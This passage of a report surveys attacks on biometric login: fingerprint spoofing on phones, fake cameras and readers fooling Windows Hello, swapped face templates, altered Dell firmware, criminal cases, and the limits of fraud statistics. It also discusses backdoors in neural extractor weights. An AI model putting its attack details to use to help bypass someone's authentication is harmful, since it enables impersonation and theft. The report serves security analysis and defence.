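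All ten phones did their matching in an isolated part of the hardware, which is meant to stay secure even if an attacker takes over the operating system. Chen and He did not have to break this isolation, because the programs inside it correctly processed images that had not come from the sensor.

The researchers demonstrated the full attack on one phone, a OnePlus 7 Pro. Their fingerprint images came from a different type of sensor, so they trained a neural network to make them look like images from the phone's sensor. The phone rejected all 1,000 unconverted test images before matching, most likely because of its liveness check, but it rejected none of the converted images at that stage. Of 200 converted images that should have matched the enrolled finger, 71% unlocked the phone.

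Chen and He calculated how long an attacker who knows nothing about the owner would need to get a match on each of the six Android phones. The slowest phone takes about one second per try, so with one enrolled finger and an FMR of 1 in 50,000, a match takes 50,000 seconds on average, or 13.9 hours. Across the six phones, the averages ranged from 2.9 to 13.9 hours with one finger enrolled, and from 40 minutes to 2.8 hours with the maximum of four or five. Most Android phones require a passcode only after 72 hours, so the attacker would usually have enough time.

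These times assume that converted images match strangers as often as ordinary ones do. If the conversion also prevented 29% of the chance matches, the attack would take about 40% longer. The phones ran software from 2021 or earlier, so the results don't show whether current models are vulnerable.

The PIN or passcode that backs up a biometric login also needs a reliable limit on guesses, because an attacker can choose the easier way in. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *Windows Hello and BitLocker PIN Lockout Bypass* that researchers with physical access got past this limit on selected PCs.

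### Cameras and readers that Windows trusted

A PC can accept a password from any keyboard because only the user knows what to type. Tsarfati points out that a camera sends a face, which is not secret, so the PC needs some assurance that the picture comes from a real camera with the user in front of it.

In 2021, Windows Hello accepted a stored picture of the user from a USB device that Tsarfati's team had built to imitate a compatible camera. Such cameras record both colour and infrared, but the login used only the infrared picture, so it succeeded even when the colour channel showed the cartoon character SpongeBob.

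The hardest part for an attacker would be getting an infrared picture of the victim. Faces look different in infrared, and Tsarfati considered it extremely difficult to convert an ordinary photograph. The attacker would have to film the victim with an infrared camera, for instance in a lift or, with better equipment, from across the street. Tsarfati had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021) lists much the same requirements and says the company released its fix on 13 July 2021.

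Blackwing found a similar weakness in the fingerprint readers of three laptops, which Dark Reading's *Researchers Undermine 'Windows Hello' on Lenovo, Dell, Surface Pro PCs* identifies as a Dell Inspiron 15, a Lenovo ThinkPad T14 and a Microsoft Surface Pro. These readers match on the chip: they extract the features, store the templates and compare them, then send the laptop only the result. A thief who intercepts the connection between them learns nothing about the owner's finger, but can try to send the laptop a false report of a match.

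To prevent this, Microsoft had designed the Secure Device Connection Protocol, which lets a PC check a fingerprint reader before using it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). According to TechHQ's *Windows Hello says goodbye to laptop security in testing*, the protocol has to establish that the reader is trustworthy and in good condition, and protect the messages between the reader and the PC. A reader can sign each result together with a fresh random number, as in signed capture, so that a recorded "yes" cannot be reused later.

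The manufacturers of two of the three laptops had not switched the protocol on, according to FindBiometrics' *White Hat Hackers Trick Windows Hello* (2023). Blackwing's researchers praised Microsoft's design but thought the manufacturers had misunderstood its purpose. They also got into the laptop that used the protocol, so switching it on isn't enough. An authenticated message shows that a particular reader found a match, but not that the right person enrolled the finger.

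### Swapping faces in the template database

Windows Hello for Business, the version for companies, stores its face templates in an encrypted file on the PC. ERNW's researchers enrolled two users, one of them an administrator of the PC, and swapped the identities attached to their templates. Each user's face then unlocked the other's account.

An administrator of one PC already controls that machine, but not the company's network. An administrator who logs in as a colleague also gets that colleague's access to the company's servers.

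Encryption doesn't prevent the swap, because everything needed to decrypt the file is on the same PC. Windows can protect a key with a PIN because the user supplies that secret from outside the PC. A face doesn't provide an exact secret, and Windows has to read the templates before it can identify the user. Insinuator concludes that protecting the templates with the PC's security chip would add little, because Windows would have to use the chip without any secret from the user, and an administrator could do the same.

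The researchers think the only real solution is to derive the key from the face itself, as a fuzzy extractor does. Microsoft would have to rebuild much of the system to do this. Even then, an administrator could use the false-accept attack that works on fuzzy vaults.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the researchers extended the attack so that the attacker doesn't need to be an enrolled user of the target PC. One of them enrolled on a separate laptop, extracted the template and implanted it in the target machine, according to TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello*.

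Microsoft already offered a defence, an optional mode called Enhanced Sign-in Security. It moves face matching into a protected area of memory that ordinary administrator rights don't give access to. ERNW's researchers expected no other fix, because Microsoft had left similar problems unsolved before. Not all devices support the mode (Petri, *Critical Vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business Could Allow Unauthorized Device Access*). Huculak (2026) reports in *Not sure whether to use Windows Hello or Enhanced Sign‑in Security?* that a Windows 11 update has extended it to external fingerprint readers.

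Germany's Federal Office for Information Security funded the work and published the full 170-page analysis in July 2026, according to Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business Full Report Has Been Released* (2026). The analysis examines a 2021 edition of Windows 10 and also describes problems at enrolment. SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026) reports that the researchers enrolled a facial mask and then logged in with it. When a user enrolled wearing accessories such as a scarf and glasses, the system also accepted another person, probably for the same reason that the FIBA patch makes different people match. These demonstrations don't show how often such mistakes would happen in an office.

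Some Samsung phones developed a comparable fault by accident. Chen and He recall that the texture of certain screen protectors interfered with the fingerprint reader. If the phone updated its template while the texture was visible, a stranger's finger could match it.

### Altered firmware and the replaced extractor

Dell's ControlVault is a circuit board that stores passwords and fingerprint templates separately from Windows. Talos found five flaws, which it named ReVault, in the board's firmware (its built-in software) and in the Windows programs that communicate with it. An attacker could use the flaws to change the firmware so that the laptop accepted any fingerprint, and the change could remain after Windows was completely reinstalled.

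This resembles the original threat of a replaced extractor, but it is simpler. On a laptop with a single owner, the attacker doesn't need the secret condition that Bolle and colleagues described, because the owner's finger still works and hardly anyone else tries the reader. The result is the same for the person at the reader whether the firmware falsifies the features, the score or the decision.

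Dell has released corrected versions, which Talos lists in one of its vulnerability reports. Talos advises owners to consider switching off fingerprint login when they leave a laptop in a risky place, such as a hotel room.

The usual protection against replaced software is a digital signature. The manufacturer signs the program with a secret key, and the device refuses to run a program whose signature isn't valid. For a neural extractor, the signature must also cover the weights file. Otherwise an attacker can make the last-layer edit that Zehavi and colleagues described without invalidating the signature. The device should also refuse to return to older versions, because flawed old software still has a valid signature. This sort of protection can also fail if secret keys are exposed. The ReVault flaws exposed keys on which the board's security depended, and an attacker who had them could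 make lasting changes to the firmware.

Isolated processing prevents other programs from accessing the extractor. Android phones use a trusted execution environment, a protected mode of the processor, and Apple uses a separate component, the Secure Enclave. Someone who takes over the operating system can't replace an extractor that runs there. They have to find a flaw in the isolated area, as Talos did on the Dell board.

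Matching on the sensor goes further by moving the extractor, matcher and templates into the reader. Matching on a card gives less protection against a Trojan because the extractor usually runs outside the card, as in the system that Martinez-Diaz and colleagues tested. A Trojan in the extractor can still send the card whatever features the attacker wants.

An authenticated link between the reader and the PC helps against a Trojan extractor only if the extractor runs inside the reader, where the PC can check the firmware before trusting the results. If the extractor runs on the PC, the link shows only that the images came from a genuine sensor, and a Trojan extractor can ignore them.

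All these measures protect the extractor that the manufacturer released. If a supplier had already put a backdoor in the weights, the manufacturer would sign them, the device would accept the signature, and the isolated area would protect the backdoor from tampering. The isolated area would also make the weights harder for an outside auditor to inspect.

### Cases that reached the police

The audits show what skilled researchers can do. Police and court records are better evidence of criminal use of these attacks than figures from companies that sell defences, although the records often describe the method only briefly.

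In 2021 Chinese state media reported that Shanghai prosecutors had charged two people over false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The pair had bought portraits and personal details, and used software to make the faces blink and nod. They then carried out an injection attack at point 2, hijacking a phone's camera feed so that the tax authority's identity check received and accepted these videos instead of a live picture.

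Criminals in India have attacked the fingerprint sensor. Customers of the Aadhaar-enabled Payment System can withdraw cash from a local agent with their Aadhaar number and a fingerprint. Police in several states have arrested people accused of copying fingerprints from property documents on land registry websites, using them to mould fake fingers and emptying the owners' accounts. This method needs no access to the payment system's software. In 2023 the authority that runs Aadhaar introduced a check for fake fingers that analyses the image of the finger as well as its minutiae.

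GoldPickaxe, a family of malicious phone apps that the security company Group-IB described in 2024, collects material for an attack. Group-IB examined the apps and found that versions of them posed as government services in Thailand and asked victims to record a video of their face and photograph their identity card. Group-IB suspected that the criminals made deepfakes from the videos to get into bank accounts. Thai police said that criminals had used captured face scans to pass banks' checks, which supports the suspicion of fraud but doesn't prove that the criminals used deepfakes.

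Authorities also publish general warnings. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, lists two from 2024: an FBI notice about generative AI in financial fraud and an alert on deepfakes from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Such warnings show that authorities take a method seriously, but not how often it succeeds.

### Counting failed selfies

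The largest count comes from Persona, which sells identity checks. It analysed just over 27 million selfies from early 2026 that had failed its checks for fraud-related reasons.

| | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

Most of the attempts were simple. About 86% were presentation attacks, and more than three-quarters involved no AI-generated content. Even among injection attacks, videos of real people were nearly three times as common as AI-generated faces. Some of these people had been tricked into recording a video, or had accepted money to record one without fully understanding its purpose. Persona had earlier reported that fraud marketplaces sold packages of personal details, documents and a video selfie for $12.

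An audit of age checks on adult websites suggests why simple attacks remain popular. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) found that 10 of 15 providers offered to estimate a user's age from a selfie, and that holding a screen showing a face up to the camera got past 5 of those 10. This was still the least effective of the three routes it tested. Three providers didn't seem to detect faces on screens. These systems estimate an age and don't compare the face with a template, so an attacker doesn't need a particular person's face, which should make them easier to pass than a bank's check.

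Persona's figures have several weaknesses, most of which the company acknowledges. It treats every failed selfie as fraudulent, so the figures include honest users whom the detector wrongly flagged. It also counts each attempt separately, so a program that tries a thousand times adds a thousand attacks. Its customers set different thresholds, so a selfie that fails at one company might pass at another.

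A more basic problem is that the count includes only attacks that failed. Suppose criminals make 900 presentation attacks and 100 injection attacks, and a detector stops 90% of the presentation attacks but only 20% of the injection attacks. The company would record 810 presentation attacks and 20 injection attacks, so injection would seem to make up 2.4% of attacks instead of 10%. Yet 90 presentation attacks and 80 injection attacks would succeed, so injection would account for almost half of the successful attacks. Persona's 14% for injection is likewise a share of the attacks its software caught, and injection's share of successful attacks could be much higher or lower.

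Companies also classify attacks differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud in September 2026 to give the industry common terms for selfie fraud. Persona's table shows why this is useful, because "deepfake" describes the content of a picture and "injection" describes how it reached the system, so one attack can be both. But Persona sells fraud detection, and shared terms would not reveal the attacks that its detectors miss.

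### Attacks that leave no record

Software makers' records have the same gap. In 2025, Microsoft fixed another flaw that allowed local spoofing of Windows Hello, and STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2025) lists the flaw as "Not Exploited". That label can mean only that nobody had reported an attack.

A successful impersonation is usually discovered because the victim notices missing money. If the attacker only reads files, the victim may never notice, and the log shows an ordinary login under the victim's name. Someone who avoids recognition leaves even less evidence, because a camera system would not normally record that it failed to find a person.

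None of the audits and cases described here involved a backdoor in the weights of a neural extractor, but this is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. The auditors examined sensor links, template files and firmware, and did not set out to test the networks for hidden triggers. A fraud investigator who found a false match would probably blame a lookalike, a deepfake or a poor threshold before suspecting a backdoor.

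To find out more, the investigator would need the picture that the system accepted. A second extractor could then check whether the face resembles the victim's, as in model pairing. If the same unusual object appeared in several disputed logins, that would suggest a trigger. Neither check is possible if the operator has kept only the similarity scores. Keeping the pictures creates a risk, however, because anyone who steals them gets the faces of every user.
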